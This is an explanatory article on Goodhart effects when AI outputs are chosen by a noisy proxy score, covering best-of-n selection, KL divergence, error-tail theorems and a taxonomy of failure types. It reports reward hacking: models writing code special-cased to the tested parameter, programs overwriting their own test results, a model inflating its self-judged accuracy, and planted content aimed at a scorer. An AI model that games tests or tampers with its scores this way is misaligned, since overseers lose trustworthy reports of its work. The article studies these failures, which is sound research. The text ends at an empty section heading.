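# Goodhart effects when AI outputs are selected by a noisy proxy score

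## Choosing among outputs with an imperfect score

Language models and other generative AI systems are partly random, so running the same prompt twice yields two different answers, one usually better than the other. Developers exploit this by having a model write many answers, scoring each one automatically and showing the user only the one with the highest score. The score is a stand-in for quality, so an answer can rank first because it is good or because its score is too high. The second possibility is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value as a guide once people start aiming at it. Researchers have proposed four mechanisms behind the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart effects. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes selecting answers this way as widespread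 despite theoretical work on its vulnerability to this kind of failure.

In an early example, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), a GPT-3 model wrote 100 solutions to each of a set of grade-school math problems. A second model, the verifier, estimated the probability that each solution was correct, and the system returned the solution with the highest estimate. Compared with taking a single answer from a fine-tuned model, this improved accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times bigger. Accuracy kept improving up to 400 solutions per problem, then fell.

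The verifier is one kind of reward model, a model that assigns a number to an output. More often, a reward model learns to predict which answers people would prefer. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 technical post, explains that this is useful because people have to check an answer carefully to judge how helpful or accurate it is, while getting a reward model's prediction takes far less work.

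An output's true utility, V, is how good it is by the standard that matters. The selector cannot see V, so it uses a proxy score, U. The error in the proxy is X, so U = V + X, in the notation of Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The reference model is the unmodified model that writes the candidates. If V is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, a wrong solution that the verifier rates at 0.9 has an error of +0.9, and a correct one that it rates at 0.7 has an error of −0.3. A system that chooses the higher-scoring of the two returns the wrong solution. X need not average zero or be unrelated to V. Cobbe and colleagues introduced error into their verifier by labelling its training examples by final answer alone, since some of those solutions had reached the right number by bad reasoning.

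### Three selection rules

The arithmetic system used best-of-n, with n = 100:

1. Draw n outputs independently from the reference model.
2. Compute the proxy score of each.
3. Return the output with the highest score.

Soft best-of-n keeps the first two steps and turns the third into a weighted lottery. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which introduced the rule, gives candidate i the probability

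exp(Uᵢ/λ) / [exp(U₁/λ) + … + exp(Uₙ/λ)],

where λ > 0 is a temperature. Take three candidates with scores 1, 2 and 3. At λ = 1 the top candidate wins 67% of the time, at λ = 0.25 it wins 98% of the time, and at λ = 4 only 42%. As λ shrinks to zero the rule becomes best-of-n, and as λ grows the choice becomes uniform, which amounts to taking one ordinary sample from the reference model. (Some later work, including Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, multiplies the score by λ instead of dividing, so that a large λ there means hard selection.) The reason to soften the choice is that no single overrated candidate then decides the outcome. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives this rationale for robot-control models, where the top score belongs more and more often to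 an overestimated candidate as n grows.

The third rule has no fixed n. The system draws one output at a time and returns the first that passes a test. The usual example is unit tests, which run a piece of code on inputs with known results. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, distinguish this accept-or-reject procedure from ranking, in which candidates compete with one another. The returned output has the same distribution as reference-model outputs that pass the test, so allowing more draws does not improve it. If 30% of a model's programs for a task are correct and all of these pass, while 10% of the wrong ones also pass, then 30 of every 37 passing programs are correct, an accuracy of 81%. Only a better test or a better model can raise this accuracy. A proof checker avoids the problem because it does not pass wrong proofs.

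All three rules leave the model's weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training on a reward model, instead adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore calls the reward model in best-of-n a reranker rather than a training objective. Because the weights stay the same, the reference model writes every output without any influence from the score, so selection can make rare outputs common but cannot create new ones. Setting n = 1 also restores the reference model exactly. Selection takes more computation, since the system has to generate n answers for each one it returns, but this can be worthwhile. OpenAI reports that for WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, best-of-64 beat the version trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because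 64 attempts could visit many more websites.

### Where the winner comes from

Best-of-n picks the output with the highest score, so only the outputs' ranking matters. Doubling or cubing every score leaves the winner unchanged. (Soft best-of-n also depends on the gaps between scores.) In *Whether or Where*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore replace each score with its quantile u, the fraction of reference-model outputs that score no higher. An output with u = 0.99 is at the 99th percentile.

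If scores are continuous, so that ties do not occur, the quantile of a random reference-model output is uniform between 0 and 1. The winner's quantile is below some level t only when all n draws are below t, which has probability tⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile:

n·u^(n−1).

When the highest-scoring of n outputs is selected, the probability density of the winner's score quantile is flat at n = 1. At n = 64, the chance that the winner lies above the 99th percentile is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or 47%, and at n = 1,000 it is nearly certain. The winner's expected true utility is the average true utility at each quantile, weighted by this density. A reward model can therefore be accurate on 99% of outputs and still lead to poor selections at n = 64 if its mistakes are all in the top 1%. Gui and colleagues point out that standard evaluations would miss this because they average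 accuracy over the whole range.

### Measuring the distance from the reference model

The number of candidates is a poor yardstick for comparing best-of-n with other methods, some of which have no n. The usual substitute is KL divergence. For a new distribution P and a reference distribution Q over outputs x,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)·log[P(x)/Q(x)].

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over outputs drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under P to its probability under Q. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

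Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use an example with two outcomes. The reference model produces a good output or a bad one, each with probability 1/2, and the score always ranks good above bad. Best-of-2 returns the bad output only when both draws are bad, which happens with probability 1/4. Its KL divergence from the reference model is therefore ¾·log(¾ ÷ ½) + ¼·log(¼ ÷ ½), or 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats. With more candidates, the divergence approaches log 2, about 0.693 nats, but cannot exceed it, because selection can at most double the probability of a good output.

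For continuous scores the divergence follows from the winner's density. As *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves, best-of-n makes an output at quantile u exactly n·u^(n−1) times as likely as the reference model does. The logarithm of that ratio is log n + (n−1)·log u. Averaged over winners, log u equals −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

The KL divergence between best-of-n outputs and the original model's outputs is 1.40 nats at n = 10, 3.62 at n = 100 and 5.91 at n = 1,000. Each tenfold increase in computation adds a little over two nats. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before true quality began to fall, and best-of-n would need around 60,000 candidates to get that far. Accepting the first output that passes a test gives a divergence of log(1/w), where w is the probability of passing. If one output in a hundred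 passes, this method takes 100 draws on average and gives 4.61 nats, about one nat more than best-of-100.

Beirami and colleagues showed that the best-of-n formula, which many papers had treated as exact for language models, is only an upper bound, because a language model has a finite set of outputs and may produce the same one twice. In the two-outcome example at n = 10, the formula gives 1.40 nats, while the true value is 0.69. The formula is accurate when repeats are unlikely, as with long free-form answers, and loose when the model has few likely outputs. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", it was already far from the true value at n of about 20. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the formula is exact when every output has its own score and the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing cumulative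 distribution.

The formula does not depend on the quality of the score. As long as repeats are unlikely, best-of-100 moves about 3.62 nats from the reference model whether it uses a good reward model or a rule that favours the text that comes last alphabetically. KL divergence measures how strongly the system has selected, but it does not measure whether the selection was useful. Developers still use it as a safeguard. In reinforcement learning, they commonly impose a KL budget, which is a cap or penalty on the divergence, hoping to keep the model among the kinds of output on which the reward model is accurate, as Kwa and colleagues explain. In best-of-n, the choice of n caps the divergence. Soft best-of-n is even more closely related to a KL budget because, as n grows with λ fixed, it converges to the distribution that achieves the highest average score for its KL divergence. *Soft Best-of-n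 Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

### Heavy and light tails

A candidate at the 99.9th percentile may owe its place to high true utility or to a large error. Which is likelier depends on how often V and X take extreme values, that is, on their tails. Kwa and colleagues use the standard definition: a quantity X is heavy-tailed if

e^(tx)·P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

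A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and light-tailed otherwise. The exponential distribution itself is only just light-tailed. When its mean is 1, the probability of exceeding x is e^(−x), which falls faster than e^(−x/2). The Gaussian, or bell curve, has a much lighter tail. The Pareto distribution, a common model of large fortunes, is heavy-tailed because its tail falls only as a power of x.

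| Distribution | P(X > 5) | P(X > 10) | P(X > 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸⁹ |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Pareto, P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x ≥ 1 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.000125 |

The exponential and the Pareto are almost equally likely to produce an error that exceeds 5, but the Pareto is about 60,000 times more likely to produce one that exceeds 20. The two could easily look the same in a modest sample of errors, yet best-of-n with a large n would search the range where they differ.

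The same contrast appears in the largest of n draws, which best-of-n selects. Its size is roughly the level that one draw in n exceeds. For a thousand draws, this level is 3.1 for the Gaussian, 6.9 for the exponential and 10 for the Pareto. For a million draws, it is 4.8, 13.8 and 100. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) builds on a classical theorem that if the distribution of the maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable shape as n grows, that shape belongs to one of three families. Gaussian scores lead to one family, Pareto scores to another, and bounded scores, such as beta-distributed ones, to the third.

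Real reward models never have strictly heavy-tailed errors. Their input length is limited, so they have finitely many possible inputs and their scores have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over its range.

### How true utility can change with n

The winner's average proxy score never falls as n grows, because an extra candidate cannot lower the maximum. Its true utility, however, can follow any of four patterns listed by Khalaf and colleagues: it may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. Gui and colleagues show that it can also level off, even when the errors are independent of quality.

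Yano and colleagues find the same four patterns for problems with a right answer, and they attribute the effects at small and large n to different causes. Going from one candidate to two helps if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. The effect at very large n depends on whether the highest scores go to correct answers or wrong ones. A reward model can score correct answers above wrong ones more than half the time and still give its highest scores to wrong ones, so an improvement at small n is weak evidence about large n. The operator sees only the proxy score, which rises in all four patterns, and needs other evidence to tell whether more selection will help, make no difference or do harm.

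## Conceptual analysis: which of the four Goodhart effects selection can produce

When true utility stops rising with n, the remedy depends on the cause. For example, a noisy score needs to be made more accurate, but a program that overwrites its own test results needs to be better isolated. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) separates four ways in which a proxy can fail once someone optimises it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) adds subtypes and simple models. In its general setting, a "regulator" sees a metric but not the goal behind it, and admits only states of a system whose metric reaches some threshold. This is the accept-or-reject rule if the states are outputs and the metric is a proxy score.

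### The four effects and their models

Regressional Goodhart means that selecting for a high proxy score also selects for favourable error. In the model U = V + X, U is the proxy score, V is the true utility and X is normally distributed noise. Suppose a reward model scores 100 summaries, and V and X are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winning score will average about 3.5, but the winner's true utility will average only about 1.8, because half the variance in scores is noise. The winner is still much better than a random summary, whose true utility averages 0. Garrabrant calls this the most benign of the four effects and the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever proxy and goal differ at all. When it is the only effect, the top-scoring output is still the best choice. A developer who also wants an estimate of that output's quality that selection hasn't inflated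 can score it again with a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first proxy's.

Extremal Goodhart means that selection reaches a region where the usual relation between proxy and true utility no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms. In one, model insufficiency, the proxy simplifies the true relation in a way that does little harm on ordinary cases. They compare it to fitting a low-degree polynomial where the higher-order terms happen to be small. Suppose an answer of L hundred words has true utility V = L − L²/10, and a reward model was trained on answers of up to 100 words. The squared term is then at most a tenth of the linear one, so the proxy U = L fits well. Best-of-n with this proxy picks the longest of the n answers, but true utility peaks at 500 words and falls back to zero at 1,000.

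The other form is a change of regime, where the relation between score and value changes past some point. In the model, V = U + x for scores up to a, and V = U + y above a. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's limit. For AI outputs, suppose a system ranks programs by speed. Down to a certain running time, faster programs have better algorithms, but any program below that time has skipped part of the work. The system could rank every ordinary program correctly and still put the broken ones first.

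Garrabrant's mathematical example is very close to best-of-n. U and V are correlated normal variables, restricted to points within a distance r of the origin. Someone draws many points and keeps the one with the largest U. With a correlation of 0.8 and r = 5, V at first rises by about 0.8 for each unit of U. But a point with U = 4.8 cannot have V above 1.4, and the point with the largest possible U has V = 0. With enough draws, the distance limit affects the selected point's V more than the correlation does.

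Causal Goodhart means that an intervention changes the proxy without the change in true utility that normally goes with it. Garrabrant's example is a person who takes up basketball in order to grow taller. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places to intervene:

- On a shared cause of metric and goal. If thorough research makes answers both more useful and higher-scoring, a developer might have the model research every question as thoroughly as it can. The answers may well improve, but the remaining differences in score come from other influences and are a poorer guide to which answer is best.
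- On an intermediary between goal and metric. Suppose correct solutions tend to have clear steps, and a verifier rewards clear steps. A template that forces clear steps onto every solution raises the scores and leaves correctness where it was.
- On the metric itself. A teacher can change the grades, and a script can write "passed" into a test log.

Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that he could not think of a good AI example of the causal Goodhart effect. Krakovna and Kumar gave one in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (2019). In a simulated environment called Rocks & Diamonds, the true objective is the number of diamonds that an agent delivers. An agent that changes its reward function to reward rocks collects more reward without delivering more diamonds.

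Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent, with other goals, that exploits the use of the proxy. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the regulator's metric is V + X, where X is the error, and an agent with goal W acts first, keeping the states in which W·X is large. This makes W correlate with X. When the regulator then selects for a high metric, it also selects for high X, and therefore for high W. A seller could do something similar by publishing web pages on which phrases that a judge overrates appear only next to its product. A system that writes answers from those pages and returns the one the judge scores highest would recommend the product more often.

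Manheim and Garrabrant treat incentives separately, as "cobra effects", named after a story, which they doubt, that people in India bred cobras because British authorities paid for dead ones. In a cobra effect, the regulator adds the metric to the agent's own goal. A contractor who earns a bonus for high reward-model scores might pad every answer, which is a causal intervention. The contractor might instead generate 1,000 answers and submit the one that scores highest, which involves no intervention and produces the same errors as best-of-n.

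### Why choosing from a fixed pool is different

Garrabrant's test for the causal effect is whether it disappears when someone merely samples a case with a large proxy value instead of making the value large. His example of sampling is choosing among algorithms by their results on test inputs, which does not change how any algorithm performs. Manheim and Garrabrant likewise say that regressional and extremal effects need selection pressure but no intervention.

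This argument can be made exact for best-of-n. For a given prompt, the reference model and the scorer determine how often each combination of V and U occurs. Best-of-n changes an output's probability by a factor that depends only on its score, so winners with a given score have the same average true utility as ordinary outputs with that score. If answers that score 9 have an average true utility of 6, winners that score 9 also average 6, whether n is 10 or 10,000. A causal effect would have to change that average, so best-of-n cannot produce one. Regressional and extremal effects can occur without such a change, because the average true utility may already be far below the score, or may fall at the highest scores, and a larger n makes high-scoring winners more common.

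*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) draws the same boundary in terms of how the optimiser works. A selection process can try any option, gets feedback on each, and is judged only on its final choice. Trying one option does not affect how good the next will be. A controller, such as a guided missile, follows a single path on which each step changes what is possible afterwards. A controller can also use selection to choose its steps. A chess program compares simulated moves before playing one, but each move it plays changes the game. Similarly, an AI agent that uses best-of-n to pick every action changes its later options each time it acts, so the argument against causal Goodhart effects applies to each choice but not to the whole run.

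A mistaken belief about causes can still do harm under pure selection, but papers disagree about which Goodhart effect this is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, imagine that informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model learns to favour length. They call selecting on such a score causal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant call such a case an ignored shared cause and say that, without an intervention, it can only worsen regressional or extremal effects.

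Their classification fits best-of-n better, because selecting long answers affects quality differently from making answers longer. Suppose length and quality each equal informativeness plus independent noise, with every term having mean 0 and variance 1. Answers of length 2 then have an average quality of 1, because longer answers in the pool tend to be more informative. If a developer instead has the model pad an average answer to length 2, its quality stays at 0. Gao and colleagues also studied reinforcement learning, where the causal label is easier to defend because training changes how the model writes. They expected the causal effect to look much like the regressional one in their data.

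### What happens when the conditions fail

The argument assumes that scores don't influence how later candidates are written, that outputs have no effects before they are scored, that the generator has not learned from the scorer, and that nobody else shapes the candidates with the scorer in mind. Keeping the weights fixed at inference time doesn't guarantee any of these conditions. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes how selection concentrates a fixed generator's outputs from repeated adaptation to a scorer, which can change prompts as well as weights.

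#### Search that feeds scores back

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that prompts a language model to write programs, scores them, and gives the model some of the better ones as a basis for new programs. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), which used an open-source system of this kind, stresses that discovery happens entirely at inference time. The model's weights never change, but the scores affect what it writes next, so the candidates are not independent draws.

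Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, ran such a search with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Each model revised programs for graphics chips over 10 to 15 rounds and saw detailed test results after every round. A new version replaced the old one only if it scored higher. In 53 cases the final program beat the original by at least 5% on the tests, but in 16 of these it did not do so on a configuration the search had never tried. Gallego traced nine of the failures to tuning for the tested configurations and two to code that gave wrong results on untested ones. Three more came from strategies that suited only the test data, and in the last two the hardware left no room for improvement. One Opus program had special code for when a parameter d equalled 2, as it did in every test. The program ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on the tests and 0.90 times as fast when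 d was 3.

Nobody had asked the models to game the tests. A branch written for the tested value of d raises the score without making the program faster in general, so it is a causal Goodhart effect. The strategies that suited only the test data are closer to overfitting, which Garrabrant mostly counts as extremal. Gallego has good evidence that information about the evaluation shapes the programs. Three task descriptions had accidentally disclosed the held-out configuration, and when Gallego removed the disclosure, all four cases in which a model had written a branch for it disappeared. This does not isolate the effect of the feedback, since both versions of the experiment included it. A model that reads about the tests in its prompt could write the same branch in a first draft, and ordinary best-of-n would then select it.

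Gallego also proves that a generator can inflate its measured score with only one bit of feedback at a time, namely which of two programs scored higher. One comparison can reveal which of two kinds of test case is more common in the test set. The generator can then write a program that does well on the more common kind and equally badly on the other, which raises the measured score and leaves true average performance unchanged. Over N test cases and k comparisons, the inflation can grow in proportion to √(k/N). Independent candidates allow much less inflation. At 95% confidence, Gallego's bound on the inflation for 1,000 rounds of one-bit feedback is about eight times as wide as the bound the same reasoning gives for 1,000 programs fixed in advance.

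Search over prompts can have the same effect. Wahi reports a prompt revision that raised a judge's pass rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Vocabulary is the intermediary here, since it normally goes with a good explanation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) adds that the record of revisions contained nothing that pointed the optimiser to the judge's sensitivity to keywords.

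Feedback also prolongs the effect of chance errors in the score. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) describes an evolutionary search for mathematical constructions in which a language model's scores were inconsistent, and scores that were high by chance interfered with the search. A candidate with a lucky score can become the parent of many others in such a search, so the effect, though still regressional, accumulates instead of being limited to one answer as in best-of-n.

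#### Outputs that act before scoring

A program or an agent's run can change files, tests or logs before the scorer reads them. If it overwrites its own result, it manipulates the metric, and the causal effect comes from the output rather than the selection rule. Selection then makes this behaviour more common among the chosen outputs. If one run in 1,000 overwrites its score with the maximum, best-of-64 has a 6% chance of including such a run, and best-of-1,000 has a 63% chance.

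When each run has its own sealed environment, the relation between score and true utility is the same for every candidate, and the decline looks statistically like a change of regime at the top of the scale. If runs share an environment, one candidate can alter the scores of the next, so the relation can differ between candidates and they are no longer independent. Recorded cases show that systems can tamper with their own evaluations.

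#### A generator trained against the same scorer

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its own verdicts about its answers to grade-school math problems. The share of answers the model judged correct rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were actually correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. A control used the same training method but rewarded agreement with the known answer. Accuracy rose by three percentage points, and the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth barely changed. This is strong evidence that training on the judge's verdicts, rather than training in general, inflated them.

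Best-of-n on the trained model with the same judge would select from a pool full of wrong answers that the judge scores highly. Training has already intervened on how the model produces outputs, so causal effects are present even at n = 1. Developers may also repair the scorer and train again, a cycle that the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls co-adaptation. A relation between score and quality that they measured in one round may then not hold in the next.

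Whether such a generator also produces adversarial effects depends on whether it counts as an agent with other goals. Gao and colleagues left adversarial effects out of their 2022 analysis because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate the scorer. That reason is weaker now, since in Gallego's experiment Opus described d = 2 as "the benchmark case" while writing a special route for it. But writing for a benchmark does not establish that a model has a separate goal. A model that has only learned habits that score well fits the description of causal Goodhart without having such a goal.

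#### Outside parties

People who know which scorer a system uses can plant content aimed at that scorer in web pages, documents or code that the system will draw on. This is the clearest adversarial case, and it can arise even when the selector only ranks a fixed pool. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) models the incentive in scientific publishing, where someone can try K small changes to raise a proxy score and keep the best, which amounts to a best-of-K selection before the system's own selection begins. If the gains have a Pareto tail with exponent α, the typical best gain grows as K^(1/α). With α = 3, going from 10 attempts to 1,000 makes it about 4.6 times larger.

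| Procedure | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n from a fixed, independent pool of inert outputs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Search that feeds scores back | Yes, and it can accumulate | Yes | Yes | Only if the generator has other goals |
| Outputs that act before scoring | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the generator has other goals |
| Generator trained against the scorer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the generator has other goals |
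| Outside parties who plant content | Yes | Yes | If they intervene on what drives the score | Yes |

### Objections to the taxonomy

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online critique, argues that regressional Goodhart is not an instance of Goodhart's law. If taller people are better at basketball on average, across the whole range of heights, then height is an imperfect measure of ability, but it does not become a worse one when a coach starts choosing players by height. The critique would reserve the term for failures beyond the unavoidable error of an imperfect correlation. Garrabrant's post already concedes much of this by listing regression to the mean and the winner's curse as examples of the regressional effect. Manheim and Garrabrant's own definition of a Goodhart effect, a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, also supports the critique, because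 that relationship does not collapse when the noise is normally distributed.

A better reply is that noise need not be normally distributed. In *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the outcome depends on how heavy the error's tail is compared with the goal's. Optimisation stays useful when the goal has the heavier tail, but it can become useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier. Gui and colleagues also find that when errors are independent and heavy-tailed, the winner's true utility eventually returns to the reference model's average. Selecting for error alone can therefore ruin a measure at high scores, even without an unfamiliar region or an intervention. The objection therefore holds only for light-tailed noise, where the term "regression to the mean" would be enough.

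However, this reply blurs the line between regressional and extremal effects, and Krakovna and Kumar say they are unsure where that line falls. In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz instead divides the effects by whether the optimiser was wrong about which variables cause which, the shape of the relation between them, or the distribution of the random parts. Under this division, extremal Goodhart is a mistake about shape, and mistaking a heavy tail for a light one is a mistake about randomness. This distinction is useful for best-of-n, although it classifies the developer's beliefs more than what happens to the outputs.

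The critique's other complaint is that "adversarial" is too broad and refers to agents, while the other categories refer to statistics. Its author had largely accepted the mixed definitions but still wanted subdivisions, such as flawed incentives and corrupted information. Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had admitted the category was less clear than the rest. He pointed to his later work, which argues that every multi-agent failure is a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. Krakovna and Kumar similarly note that an adversary can exploit any gap between proxy and goal, and Mateusz treats the adversarial case as one way for conditions to change between learning and use. This suggests using "adversarial" as an additional label to identify who exploited an error and why, while still using one of the other three categories to explain how the error raised the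 score.

A more practical problem is that papers use the terms inconsistently. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) uses "regressional" for a correlation that breaks at the optimum, which sounds more like Garrabrant's extremal effect. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) calls an effect extremal whenever more optimisation past some threshold makes the true outcome worse. Under that definition every downturn is extremal, so the label doesn't help explain why a downturn happens.

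### Telling the causes of a downturn apart

Suppose accuracy under best-of-n peaks at n = 64 and then falls. The cause could be heavy-tailed noise, a reward model that overvalues length, a few programs that tamper with their tests, or planted text. The curve alone is not enough to tell which, because any of these can lower average true utility at the highest scores. Gao and colleagues showed that independent normal noise could not produce the downturn in their own results, which left other kinds of noise or another Goodhart effect. They judged extremal Goodhart the most likely cause.

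How far true utility falls can show whether the proxy's error depends on output quality. If the error is independent of quality, a better output is always at least as likely to win as a worse one, so best-of-n cannot do worse on average than a single draw from the reference model. If average true utility falls below that level, the error must depend on quality, as when the scorer is least reliable on bad outputs. A decline that stops at or above that level can occur whether or not the error depends on quality.

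Scoring the winners again also helps. If a judge's scores for the same text vary and the winners lose their lead when rescored, the lead was noise. If the winners keep their lead with the same judge but lose it with an independent one, the first judge has a consistent bias, which a developer can look for by changing one feature of the outputs at a time.

Gui and colleagues kept 256 answers to each of 500 math problems fixed and varied only the reward models' input. When the input had answers but no questions, one model, Tulu, selected worse answers as n rose beyond 4, and accuracy had dropped by six percentage points at n = 256. When they kept the question's place in the conversation but masked its content, the drop was 0.8 points, which could be chance. Missing information therefore cannot fully explain the larger drop. The unfamiliar format is a likelier explanation, and that would make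 the effect extremal.

A developer can detect a causal effect by comparing outputs that have the same score but arose in different ways, for instance with and without feedback from the scorer. Selection alone would leave their average true utility equal, so a difference suggests an intervention. A held-out check during a search can also show when the intervention happened. In three searches that Gallego followed round by round, performance on the tests and on the held-out configuration moved together until a revision introduced test-specific code, and then they diverged.

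Identifying an adversarial effect also requires evidence about the other party. Errors are hard to explain as noise if they consistently serve one party's interests and appear only after that party could have learned which scorer the system uses.

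## Proofs when the scoring error is independent of quality

In the simplest case, a reward model's errors have nothing to do with how good an output is. The model is as likely to overrate an excellent summary by three points as a poor one. The proxy score is U = V + X, where the error X is independent of the true quality V, and regressional Goodhart is the only one of the four effects at work. Kwa and colleagues think real errors violate this assumption, but it makes exact answers possible, which show how much damage noise can do by itself.

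When the scoring error is independent of quality, a better output is always at least as likely to be selected as a worse one. Selection may therefore fail to improve average quality, but it cannot make it worse than the reference model's.

### Gaussian quality and Gaussian error

Suppose V and X are normal with mean 0 and variances a and b. By Bayes' rule, the density of V among outputs with score u is proportional to

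exp(−v²/2a) · exp(−(u − v)²/2b).

Completing the square in v gives another normal distribution, with variance ab/(a + b) and mean

E[V | U = u] = u · a/(a + b).

Expected true utility is a/(a + b) times the score, so it rises linearly with the score. With a = b = 1, outputs that score 4 have an average true utility of 2, and those that score 10 average 5. The highest-scoring of n outputs has an average true utility of 1.8 at n = 100, 2.7 at n = 10,000 and 3.4 at n = 1,000,000. This average keeps rising as n grows, but slowly, because high Gaussian scores are rare.

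The score predicts quality less well among the top outputs. Its correlation with quality is 0.71 over all outputs but only about 0.30 within the top 1%, because selection removes most of the variation in score and leaves much of the variation in quality. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that the correlation above a score threshold tends to zero as the threshold rises. They call this pattern benign because expected quality still grows without limit. A low correlation among the top-scoring outputs therefore does not show that further selection is useless.

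### Two theorems about high thresholds

Kwa and colleagues model selection as keeping only outputs whose proxy score U is at least t, then letting t grow. Their results carry over to best-of-n. If the runner-up scored s, the winner is distributed like a random reference-model output that scores above s. The winner's expected true utility is therefore an average of E[V | U > s] over the possible runner-up scores, and those scores grow without limit as n does.

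The heavy-tail theorem has three assumptions besides independence:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential. If X₁ and X₂ are two independent errors, P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X > x) tends to 2 as x grows. This is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and Pareto and log-normal distributions both satisfy it.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some p > 1, tᵖ·P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to 0.

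Then E[V | U ≥ t] tends to E[V], so selecting for an extremely high score gives outputs that are no better on average than the reference model's.

The light-tail theorem also assumes independence and a finite mean for V. It requires that V have no upper bound and that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tend to 0 as t grows, as it does for Gaussian errors. Then E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit, whatever the shape of V's tail.

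Neither theorem covers exponential errors. They are not subexponential, and the ratio in the light-tail condition stays at 1/e however large t becomes. If V is a standard Gaussian and X is exponential with mean 1, the average true utility of the selected outputs levels off at 1.

The proof of the light-tail theorem compares outputs with V below an arbitrary level c to outputs with V above c + 1. An output in the first group reaches the threshold t only if its error exceeds t − c, while for the second group any error above t − c − 1 is enough. By assumption, errors above t − c become vanishingly rare relative to errors above t − c − 1 as t grows. For a standard Gaussian, an error above 19 is about 300 million times as likely as one above 20. So among the outputs that reach the threshold, the second group eventually outnumbers the first by any given factor, which pushes the average V above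 c. Since this holds for every c, the average V grows without bound.

### One large jump

The heavy-tail theorem depends on how the sum of two independent quantities becomes large. For two Pareto errors with P(X > x) = 1/x³, the sum can exceed 20 because both errors exceed 10 or because at least one exceeds 20. The first has probability one in a million. The second has probability of about 1 in 4,000, which is 250 times as likely. For two standard Gaussians, both exceeding 10 is about 10⁴² times as likely as at least one exceeding 20. The exponential is again the boundary, since e⁻¹⁰ · e⁻¹⁰ = e⁻²⁰ makes the two events about equally likely.

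When true utility V and error X are both Gaussian, a very high score most likely comes from high V combined with a large error. When X is heavy-tailed and V has a lighter tail, it most likely comes from a very large error alone. Such an error puts the output past the threshold whatever the value of V, so V has the same distribution as in an ordinary output.

If quality V has a heavier tail than error X by the same margin, the theorem applies with V and X exchanged. The average error at extreme scores then approaches the average error over all outputs, and quality accounts for nearly all of an extreme score.

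The conclusion can fail if p does not exceed 1. Suppose P(X > x) falls as 1/x³ and P(V > x) as 1/x^3.5. Among outputs that score above t, the share whose high score comes from true utility shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. But each of those outputs has a true utility of about t, so their contribution to the average grows as √t. The average true utility therefore rises without limit, even though nearly every selected output scored high because of error. A user who sees one answer would almost always get an ordinary one, with a tiny chance of an extremely good one.

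### The proof in four regions

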